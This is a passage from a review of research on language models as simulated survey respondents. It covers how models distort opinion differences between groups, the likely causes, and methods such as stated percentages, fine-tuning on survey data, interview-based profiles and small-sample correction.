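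The models in Ratto's study were less accurate than the survey average, which is harder to beat when groups differ little. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates an estimate by how many members of a group a pollster would have to interview to match its accuracy. For 20 demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, using the overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as interviewing 36 members of each. For party groups in newer polls, it was only as accurate as interviewing 11, presumably because party members are further from the average. The small model OLMo 3 7B was less accurate than the overall result in both tests, equivalent to 6 interviews in the first and 3 in the second.

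### Does party explain which gaps grow?

The results on party, religion and ethnic origin fit the idea that models exaggerate differences between parties and shrink or reverse other differences, but several other results do not.

| Study | Traits compared | Subject | Models and prompt | Simulated differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues | Party | Feelings about the parties | ChatGPT 3.5, with a full profile | About 9% too large |
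| Bisbee and colleagues | Party | Feelings about the parties | Falcon-40B, with a profile | About 30 points instead of 55 |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Party, ideology, religion, income | The economy | Three assistants, told to answer as a group | About twice the real size |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | The same | The economy | The assistants' base models | About 70% of the real size |
| Chen and colleagues | Politics, education, race, sex, region | American attitudes | Four models, profile with party | Medians of 1.3 to 4.1 times the real size |
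| Chen and colleagues | Country, education, age, sex | Values in 63 countries | Four models, profile without party | Medians of 2.0 to 4.7 times the real size |
| Wang and colleagues | Income, religion, race and other traits | Inequality and national identity | Eleven models, profile without party and eight answers | Median of 0.21 times the real size |
| Ratto | Sex, age, education, race, income, work | Seven areas, including health and crime | Three leading models, persona prompts | Too large or too small, depending on the topic |
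| Jang and colleagues | Sex, age, education, region, marital status | Korean public policy | Six models, profile with a life story | Right direction in 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Job role, education | Work | 37 models, one fact changed | 1.07 and 0.75 times the real size |
| *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* | Ideology and three other traits | Life in Baltimore | Profile with earlier answers | Right direction for all but ideology |

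Models can make the differences between parties too small or too large. They were too small in Falcon and in Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models, and they vary between newer models. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Aiello (2026) had models create social networks among simulated Americans, then compared each person's contacts with those the real respondent had reported. Some models separated Democrats from Republicans too strongly, while others mainly gave people in every group too few Republican contacts. In the Baltimore study, ideology was the only one of four traits for which the simulation failed to predict the direction of differences. In a pilot for that study, the simulation was right about ideology on only 12 of 32 questions.

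Models can also exaggerate differences between other groups. *Diverse, but Divisive* (2024) reports that models exaggerate how much men and women differ over the harms of misinformation. The strongest counterexample is Chen and colleagues' test on the World Values Survey, because the prompts did not mention party. The simulated gaps between countries, education levels, age groups and sexes were still typically at least twice their real size.

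Chance inflates some of those ratios. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from the full surveys, with 14,704 American respondents and 91,774 in the international data, but simulated only about 100 people per question. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups, which random variation tends to widen. If 100 simulated people were split into five equal groups and each person had an even chance of choosing either side, the highest and lowest groups would still be about 26 points apart on average. Models' answers are usually more one-sided, which reduces the effect, but some of the divides that appeared only in the simulation may be due to chance.

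The largest results are too big to be explained by chance alone. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulations. With seven political categories and 100 people, chance would explain about 6 percent on average. The simulated difference by education in views on government responsibility was 74 points, with a confidence interval of 60 to 86, while the real difference was under 5 points. Models can therefore exaggerate demographic differences as well as political ones.

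### Other reasons the studies disagree

The size of the real difference probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a model always puts two groups 20 points apart. The gap ratio is 4 if the real difference is 5 points and 0.5 if it is 40 points. The same model would therefore seem to exaggerate differences in a study with many small ones and compress them in a study of large ones. Wang and colleagues excluded real differences below 5 points, while Chen and colleagues included questions on which people hardly differed. These choices can't explain the whole disagreement, because the models Wang and colleagues tested also missed many differences well above 5 points that the regression reproduced.

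Including party in the profile may change the results even when a researcher is comparing other groups. Suppose 80 percent of one religious group and 40 percent of another are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans. Suppose also that 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy, whatever their religion. Support in the two religious groups is then 62 and 46 percent. If the profile includes party and the model exaggerates the party difference, putting support at 90 and 10 percent, the religious groups would come out at 74 and 42 percent. The difference between them would double from 16 points to 32. If the profile gives religion but not party, and the model does not infer party from religion, the difference disappears.

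The same model could therefore exaggerate a religious difference under one prompt and remove it under another. Bisbee and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. Two real people's ratings differed by 10 points, but their simulated copies' ratings differed by less than 1 point when the prompt omitted political traits. Adding party to Wang and colleagues' profiles and rerunning the models would test this explanation directly.

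The distortion also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found less compression in larger models, while Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied opinions to demographic groups more tightly than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. These results are compatible if more capable models generally put groups further apart, which would correct differences that were too small and worsen those that were already too large. Training as an assistant may have a similar effect, since it widened the differences in all three of Grief-Albert and colleagues' pairs and can also narrow the range of answers within each group.

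Widening or narrowing a real gap between groups doesn't change its direction, so reversed differences need another explanation. Jang and colleagues' models were right about half the time or less, which is consistent with having learned little about how Korean groups differ on those policies. The reversal between Catholics and atheists looks less like chance, because seven of 11 models produced it, while only about one in nine of the clear differences in the models' answers was reversed overall. The models may share a mistaken association between religious groups and views about government.

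## Why models distort the groups they simulate

A model may exaggerate group differences because it stereotypes, its training text is polarised, it copies a mistake people make, or a persona prompt invites one typical answer for each kind of person. These causes can work together, and most of the evidence fits more than one. Models also make some groups too similar, most likely because of the prompt and the way researchers read the answers.

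### Stereotyping by contrast

Many people think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17 percent of them are. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain such errors by contrast. Old age is slightly more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, so it comes to mind first and people give it too much weight. In one version of their model, the share of a group G that people believe gives answer t is:

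believed share ∝ P(t | G) × (P(t | G) / P(t | not G))^θ

P(t | G) is the real share of the group that gives the answer, and P(t | not G) is the share in the comparison group. θ is the strength of the stereotype. When θ is 0, people's beliefs are correct, and higher values give more weight to answers that distinguish the group. The last step rescales the shares so they add up to 1.

Suppose 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy. With θ = 1, the weight on support in the first group is 0.7 × (0.7/0.4) = 1.225, and the weight on opposition is 0.3 × (0.3/0.6) = 0.15. Believed support is 1.225/1.375, or 89 percent. The same calculation gives 16 percent for the second group, so the 30-point gap grows to 73 points. Even with θ = 0.25, the gap would grow to 43 points.

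The model also implies that people's beliefs about a group depend on which group they compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by briefly showing people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35 percent of answers wrongly named the rarer colour as the more common one. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, the figure rose to 46 percent. The effect varied considerably across similar experiments, but it was significant when the researchers pooled them.

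Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the idea to six language models. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, most with a seven-point scale, and asked the models where each party stood. They compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves, using a simpler formula from Bordalo and colleagues:

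believed average of G = (1 + γ) × real average of G − γ × real average of the other group

If γ is the same for both parties, the gap ratio is 1 + 2γ. The average γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, which implies gap ratios of 2.2 to 4.3. These averages may overstate the typical exaggeration, because γ, like the gap ratio, becomes very large when the parties hardly differ. The models also placed the party, while the survey respondents placed themselves. A party's platform may be more extreme than its supporters' views, which would raise γ without any stereotyping.

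The fact that models exaggerate does not show that contrast is the cause. Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether models moved each party's average towards its most distinctive answers. Most did, but Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 did not for Republicans. The test also does little to separate contrast from other causes of exaggeration, which would tend to move the averages the same way. On a questionnaire about moral values, γ ranged from −0.33 to 0.90, and the negative value means that one model made the parties more alike.

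Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotyping predicts the largest errors where a group's most distinctive answer is uncommon. In their human data, people misjudged conservatives' average by only 0.09 points on a six-point scale when the most distinctive answer was also the most common one. They were off by 1.06 points on a question about caring for the vulnerable, where the distinctive answers were far from the most common one. Checking for the same pattern in language models' errors would be a sharper test of whether they, too, stereotype by contrast.

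### Text by partisans and outsiders

A model could also exaggerate because its training text does. The evidence about who writes that text is indirect. *Perceived Political Polarization* (2015) used over thirty years of American election surveys and found that people who saw the parties as furthest apart were the most likely to vote, try to persuade others and give money to campaigns. If they also write more about politics, which seems likely, models learn disproportionately from people who overestimate the divide.

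News coverage may add to the problem. Levendusky and Malhotra (2014) randomly assigned Americans to read articles describing either a polarised or a moderate electorate. Those who read about polarisation placed typical Democrats and Republicans further apart. *The Perception Gap* reports that the most politically engaged Americans spend the most time on media that portray the other side as extreme.

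In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether training text can make a model partisan. They had 56 models complete 2,000 sentences each, beginning with "We are" or "They are". Across the base models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". In four collections of web text used for training, the corresponding figures were 68 and 69 percent. Most individual models did not differ significantly from this human text.

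The researchers then further trained several small models on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans. The positive bias towards "we" rose from 86 to 361 percent, and the negative bias towards "they" from 82 to 550 percent. When they removed positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" from the tweets before training GPT-2, the model's biases stayed near or below their original level. This is good evidence that partisan text can make a model's output hostile. It is weaker evidence about simulated surveys, because the sentences measure tone, and a model can sound hostile but still correctly estimate what share of Republicans support a policy.

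Grief-Albert and colleagues' results are evidence against polarised training text being the main cause of exaggeration. Their base models, which are closest to that text, made groups too similar to each other, and only the assistants built from them exaggerated the differences. The base models may have learned exaggerated differences that barely showed in their output, but even then, something in assistant training must have brought those differences out.

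Outsiders write much of the text about some groups, which may be why models resembled outsiders' imitations in Angelina Wang and colleagues' experiment. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examined this using questions on which insiders and outsiders are known to disagree, such as how willing a party's supporters are to undermine democracy. Ordinary persona prompts, which list a few traits, did not reproduce this difference well. The researchers then gave base models life stories in interview form, averaging about 2,500 tokens, which brought the answers up to 87 percent closer to those of real partisans on one measure of distance. The models had therefore learned something about how insiders think that the short prompts did not bring out.

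### Copying a human mistake

People who guess others' opinions make errors similar to the models'. According to The Monkey Cage (2016), a political science blog, Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that Americans think 38 percent of Republican supporters earn over $250,000 a year, when 2 percent do. A model that learned from what people write about each other could repeat such errors even if it did no stereotyping of its own.

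Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* describes a survey in which Levendusky and Malhotra asked 510 people for their own positions and their guesses about typical supporters of each party. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 and Republicans at 4.5. People guessed 2.9 and 5.1, a gap of 2.2 points instead of 1.1. Levendusky and Malhotra put the exaggeration at 84 percent on cutting the capital gains tax. These errors are about as large as those of the assistants in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, although the questions were different.

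Jeoung and colleagues' results allow a comparison between people and models on the same questions. Survey respondents who placed the two parties had an average γ of 0.44, which is a gap ratio of about 1.9. The models' ratios ranged from 2.2 to 4.3. By this rough measure, an error as large as the respondents' would account for three quarters of the exaggeration in the mildest model and about a quarter in the most extreme ones. Copying people's mistakes could therefore explain much of the exaggeration, but the models exaggerated more than people did.

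The human error is also lopsided. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 partisans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans' error about Democrats was 0.24. Chatbots told to represent each party were also more extreme than its real supporters. Models may have learned this lopsided view, which would help explain why several studies found larger errors for simulated Republicans. A shortage of text by Republicans would also help explain those errors.

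Later research casts doubt on part of the finding about people. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl had participants place 20 imaginary Democrats and 20 imaginary Republicans along an 11-point scale on abortion, border control or guns, instead of guessing each party's average position. With this method, participants underestimated the average partisan's extremity about as often as they overestimated it, but they underestimated the standard deviation within each party by more than half. Their spread ratio was therefore below 0.5, similar to the 0.4 that Bisbee and colleagues found for ChatGPT 3.5.

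Participants underestimated the variation within their own party nearly as much as within the other. Democrats, for example, underestimated the standard deviation among Republicans by 1.46 points and among Democrats by 1.37. Training a model on more text by members of a group might therefore do little to stop it from understating the variation within that group.

Part of the error may come from party labels such as "Democrat" or "Republican" in the prompt. Druckman, Klar and colleagues argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that people asked about a party think of politically engaged ideologues, who are not typical of its voters, and a label could have the same effect on a model. Bisbee and colleagues got milder answers from first-person prompts, which fits this idea, since people describe themselves more accurately than they describe their opponents.

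### What a list of traits suggests

A persona prompt may exaggerate group differences just by mentioning the groups. If someone told you ten facts about a stranger and asked you to guess the stranger's opinion, you would probably assume that the facts were relevant. A model that makes the same assumption would give too much weight to facts like voter registration, as ChatGPT did in Bisbee and colleagues' simulation.

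*Answering the persona, not the person* gives the most detailed evidence. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as 14,000 real people from 28 European countries. Each prompt gave 31 facts about the person, including 21 personal values, such as how much they cared about following rules. These facts explained 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, but 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Random error in the human answers makes people look less predictable than they are, but it would explain the whole gap with GPT-5-mini only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical answer.

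The models relied most on the facts about a person that were closest in meaning to the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, how much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14 percent in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers, at 36 percent. Averaged over all the questions, personal values contributed almost five times as much variance to GPT-5-mini's answers as to people's, while country contributed about 40 percent less. With the same prompt, the model therefore exaggerated differences between people with different values and understated differences between countries.

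To check that the model was using these facts, the researchers removed the three most influential ones for each question. This eliminated about half of the variation that the profile had explained, and the remaining facts made up for only 14 to 19 percent of the loss. When they removed only the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite for country when they tested four models on the World Values Survey. Three of the four tied opinions too closely to country on nearly every question. This may be because the profiles in their test gave the models little else to use, though the models and questions also differed. If so, the weight a model puts on a trait depends on the other traits in the prompt.

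### Best guesses read as a sample

A model can predict people's answers well and still simulate a group poorly, because its answers vary too little. Suppose a profile explains 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, and the best predictor based on that profile gives each person the average answer of everyone who shares it. The predictor's answers have only 19 percent of the human variance, so their standard deviation is √0.19, or 44 percent, of the real one. Every group average is correct, but simulated people with the same profile never disagree. The other 81 percent of the variance comes from differences the profile doesn't capture, which are lost when the predictor gives the average answer.

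On a yes/no question, the best guess for each person is their group's most common answer, but guessing this way also distorts the group averages. If two groups are equally large, and 70 percent of one and 40 percent of the other support a policy, guessing "yes" for everyone in the first and "no" for everyone in the second is right for 65 percent of people. Drawing answers at random in the true proportions is right for only 55 percent. But the more accurate method widens the gap between the groups from 30 points to 100.

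The table compares this error with stereotyping by contrast at θ = 1.

| Real support in the two groups | Real gap | Gap with the most common answer | Gap with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 30 points | 100 points | 73 points |
| 52% and 48% | 4 points | 100 points | 12 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 0 points | 31 points |

Contrast widens the gap in every row, while best guesses erase it in the last, where both majorities agree.

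The results from Europe suggest that models do give something close to best guesses. If the 31 facts explain 19 percent of the variance, the answers of two real people with the same facts should correlate at about 0.19. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the person in the prompt, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. Both models therefore predicted that person's answers better than another real person with the same facts would have, although the real person would have been a more realistic respondent. A regression fitted to human answers predicted much better than either model, reaching 0.44.

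Other research supports this. In a shopping experiment, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that several models captured which combinations of brand and promotion people preferred but lost most of the variation between shoppers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between a model's errors on 133 questions and those of a rule that predicts the average answer for everyone. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because any predictor tends to do worse on questions that divide people more.

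Keeping only a model's most likely answer causes part of the problem, but sampling answers from the model's probabilities does not solve it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) sampled each answer this way, and party still explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as among real people. *Answering the persona, not the person* put each question to GPT-5-mini three times, and the variation between its answers was only 12 percent as large as the human variation that the profile left unexplained. The models' own probabilities are too concentrated on a few answers, and training on human feedback tends to produce this kind of concentration.

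Models' best guesses about individuals cannot fully explain the distortion either, because the models still exaggerated when Jeoung and colleagues asked for a party's position instead of one supporter's answer.

### Which causes can shrink a difference

On a yes/no question, the contrast formula always moves two groups apart, so it cannot explain compression. Polarised text and human misperceptions that models copy also push the parties apart. A lack of text about a group could cause compression, though, by leaving a model with little information about how that group differs from others.

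Compression is easy to explain if models give their best guess for each persona. This fits the Korean survey question on which practically every persona chose the majority's position. Relying on one trait at the expense of others, as with values and country in Europe, also explains compression. A strong default answer can compress responses too. When asked how interested they were in politics, 33 percent of the Europeans said "quite interested", compared with 80 percent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's. That left little room for groups to differ, and it was the only question on which the profile produced less variation in both models than among people.

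An experiment to separate the causes would change one thing at a time while using the same model, the same real people, and questions like those in all three rows of the table above.

| Change | Cause it tests | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mention atheists or Protestants before asking about Catholics | Contrast | The answers for Catholics change |
| Remove partisan text from training | Polarised text | The gap between parties shrinks |
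| Have people guess the same groups' answers | Copied misperception | The model's errors are largest where people's are |
| Add a trait that hardly affects real opinions | Traits as a signal | A new difference appears |
| Ask for percentages instead of one person's answer | Best guesses | Gaps and spread move closer to the real ones |

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, swapped the party label of simulated people while keeping their 12 other traits. They measured how much these personas' views of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10, shifted after reading balanced information. Swapping the label changed the average shift by 0.38 points for personas with the other traits of real Democrats, but by only 0.13 for those with the other traits of real Republicans. Keeping the label and changing the other traits changed the average shift by 0.23 to 0.28 points, so the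 label was not the only influence. Running the same label swap on ordinary opinion questions would show how much of an exaggerated party gap comes from the label alone.

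## Methods for making simulated opinions more accurate

Researchers have tried four main ways to reduce these distortions: asking the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, training it on survey results, giving it more information about each person, and combining its answers with those of real people. Each method may correct a group's average, the gap between groups, or the spread within groups without correcting the other two.

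### Asking for percentages

The easiest method, which needs no new data, is to ask the model to estimate a group's answers instead of playing one of its members. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this with two ways of getting a distribution from simulated answers. One reads the probabilities of the answer letters. The other has the model write 30 letters in a row, as if 30 members of the group were answering in turn.

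They tested five models on 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 letters | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
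| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. Letter probabilities did worse than an even split across the options, which scored 0.363. The 30-letter method was at a disadvantage because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

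A simpler experiment suggests why the methods differ. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. A model can therefore have the right distribution available and still fail to answer in those proportions.

Asking for percentages mainly corrects the spread of answers within a group, because the model can assign a percentage to minority answers instead of leaving them out. It does less to correct the gap between groups. Jeoung and colleagues found that models exaggerated party differences even when asked where each party stood. In the book survey, models prompted with only a group label estimated that 25 percent of Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 12 percent. Showing the models real results for five similar questions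 greatly reduced this error.

Crowd workers who guessed the same distributions on two of the three surveys scored 0.250, while GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are poor judges of what others think and nobody would base a survey on their guesses.

Later tests mostly support asking models for a distribution directly. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate on nine tasks when they stated a distribution than when they answered repeatedly as individuals. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tended to be more accurate when they answered as individuals. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated individuals and last when it stated percentages. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found no consistent benefit from averaging 16 personas instead of asking for percentages directly.

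A base model may be a better choice when a researcher needs individual replies rather than percentages. The researcher can also create artificial people by drawing answers at random from the stated percentages, but drawing each answer separately loses the relations between one person's answers. Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the shape of the stated distribution but makes its most common answer the one the model itself would give. This describes the model's behaviour better, but it can't bring the result closer to real people when the model's own answer is wrong.

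### Training on survey results

Survey archives contain thousands of examples of how particular groups answered particular questions, and a model can learn from them directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups to each. They called the dataset SubPOP and left out every poll that OpinionQA had used. They then trained four base models to reduce this penalty, averaged over questions and groups:

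penalty = sum over answers of real share × ln(real share / model's share)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a common answer very little probability, so training to reduce it directly counters flattening. Suppose 60 percent of a group say yes and 40 percent say no. A model that puts "yes" at 75 percent receives a penalty of 0.05. A model that puts it at 99 percent receives 1.18, because it leaves only 1 percent for the answer that 40 percent of the group gave.

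On OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094, a reduction of 32 percent. For the three smaller models it fell by 37 to 40 percent. For comparison, splitting responses evenly across the answer options gave a distance of 0.178, and two samples of real people differed by 0.031. The improvement carried over to 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, where the distance for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.160 to 0.096.

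Suh and colleagues also tested groups that were not in the training data. For four such age groups, training Llama 2 7B removed about 45 percent of the error above the level expected from sampling real people, compared with 47 percent for the 22 groups in the training data.

Such an improvement might only mean that the model had moved closer to Americans in general. To check, the researchers named one education level in the prompt and compared the predictions with the real answers of people at every level. Before training, the named level made little systematic difference. After training, the predictions were closest to the answers of people with similar education, although the training data had covered only two of the six levels. Training therefore made the differences between groups more accurate, as well as the average and the spread, but the researchers did not measure whether those differences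 were still too large or too small.

More training data should help further, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times as large as SubPOP would reduce the distance between Mistral 7B's predictions and human responses from 0.096 to 0.07.

A later test is less favourable. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on SubPOP and had them simulate individual people's answers to two newer Pew questions. One asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The average answers were off by 45 and 33 percent of their true values, respectively. Models that received only a list of traits, with no extra training,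 were off by 48 and 31 percent. Two questions are weaker evidence than an average over hundreds, but they show that a model trained on surveys can still be far off on new questions from the same panel.

Other researchers train models on individual answers instead of the share of a group that gave each answer. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), one such project used about 2.9 million responses from social science experiments, and its two models had 26 and 30 percent less error than GPT-4o on experiments left out of their training data.

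Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how far a group departs from it, so it has to learn how groups differ, not the national average itself.

Imam compared it with two Claude models and with a simple statistical model that adds a group's typical departure on earlier questions. Errors in the table are again the share of answers that would have to change.

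| Test | Imam's model | Statistical model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of group differences, familiar surveys | 84.3% | 76.8% | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| Error on 278 held-out questions, mostly from familiar surveys | 0.0449 | 0.0509 | | |
| Error on a sample of results from new questions | 0.0468 | | 0.0369 | 0.0331 |

The directions are far better than in Jang and colleagues' Korean study, but the models there were assigned individual personas and given no real results. The small lead over Claude is not statistically clear, and is partly due to Claude rounding to whole percentages, which often made it predict no difference. On new questions, where a simulation would be most useful, both Claude models were more accurate.

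Imam founded Bineric AI, which is developing a commercial simulation platform based on the model. The company has not released the model or its training data, and the paper doesn't say where the data came from, so nobody else can reproduce the results. However, the paper reports several comparisons in which the model did worse, which makes its other figures more believable.

### More information about each person

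A list of traits does little to explain why one Republican disagrees with another, and interviews can supply some of the missing information. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then answered as each participant.

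Given only demographic traits, Claude matched 60.4 percent of a participant's answers to the General Social Survey. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent. Claude's match rate rose to 69.4 percent with interviews, 69.3 percent with survey answers, and 72.8 percent with both. The questions Claude had to predict were removed from the prompt. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

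The extra information also roughly halved all three kinds of error.

| Measure | Traits only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, relative to real people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The last row shows how strongly the simulation sorts people by ideology, so a value above 0.26 means it exaggerates the differences between liberals and conservatives. This exaggeration hides some of the flattening in the second row. If these averages held for a single question, the spread among people with the same ideology would have risen from about 60 percent of its real size to about 83 percent.

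Accuracy also became more equal across groups. With traits only, the best and worst predicted ideological groups were 7.9 percentage points apart. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 5.2 points, which matched the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers two weeks later. The gap between education levels fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap between levels of religious attendance rose from 2.7 to 3.9. Interviews alone did not clearly reduce the gap between ideological groups, and they increased the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, so the survey answers seem to account for most of the improvement.

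The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the scored questions, and gave the model grounds to infer answers to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a student probably has no workplace supervisor. Much of a two-hour interview may be unnecessary, since interviews with 80 percent of the transcript removed still gave 67.1 percent accuracy.

Park and colleagues also combined this method with training an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. With interviews and surveys, the trained model reached 75.2 percent, the best result in the study. It reached only 62.2 percent with demographic traits alone, so training did not make up for missing information about the person.

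In economic games, richer profiles did not improve predictions of how people divided or invested money, and no version of Claude did better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

A second group of researchers reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins, for which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over an average of 2.4 hours. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares these people's answers in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, with the answers of twins built on GPT-4.1.

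Across 164 outcomes, twins built from full profiles scored 0.748 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Twins built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The full profiles helped more in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, with an average correlation between twins and people of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic twins.

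Both results are possible at once. If two people rate something 2 and 4, their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers rank the two people correctly.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they copied.
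- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers of twins built only from demographic facts.
- **Unequal representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias.** They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Excessive rationality.** They knew facts that people did not, and failed to make some common errors of judgement.

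The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their questions did. Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes from other survey attitudes and from interviews that covered related subjects. The twins were built from 500 questions, mostly about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, and the new studies used to test them were often about other subjects. Park and colleagues' failure on economic games fits this explanation. They also used a newer model, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and found modest performance at best. Rich profiles therefore help most when they contain information closely related to the question, and a twin that predicts political attitudes well may be little better than a stereotype on a new subject.

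### Correcting the model with a small human sample

All these methods leave errors of unknown size. A small survey can measure the average error and subtract it:

corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + (average real answer − average prediction) in the human sample

Suppose a model predicts the answers of 10,000 people whose traits appear in census records, and estimates support for a policy at 62 percent. A researcher then asks 100 randomly chosen people, and 50 percent support it. The model had predicted 58 percent for those 100 people, which is 8 points too high. Subtracting this error from the original estimate gives a corrected estimate of 62 − 8 = 54 percent.

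The result is higher than the survey's own 50 percent because the model predicted slightly less support among these 100 people than in the population. The correction uses the model only to adjust for chance differences between the respondents and the population. If the sample is random, the estimate is right on average even when the model is badly biased.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple approximation. If well-scaled predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, and the census file is very large, then n respondents become as informative as:

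n / (1 − R²)

Simulated answers that predict people's real answers with an R² of 0.10 improve the precision of a survey estimate as much as adding 11 percent more respondents. The average correlation between digital twins and the people they simulate is 0.20, which implies an R² of 0.04 at best, equivalent to adding about 4 percent more respondents.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from the General Social Survey and a national health survey, using census data on more than three million people. Conventional prediction methods trained on earlier answers increased the effective sample size by 7 to 12 percent when estimating average answers. The best language models increased it by less than 3 percent, but they need no earlier answers to the same question. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a conventional method trained on nearly 1,000 respondents.

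A poor model can make the estimate less precise, so researchers often use only a fraction of its adjustment, written λ:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (prediction for everyone − prediction for the human sample)

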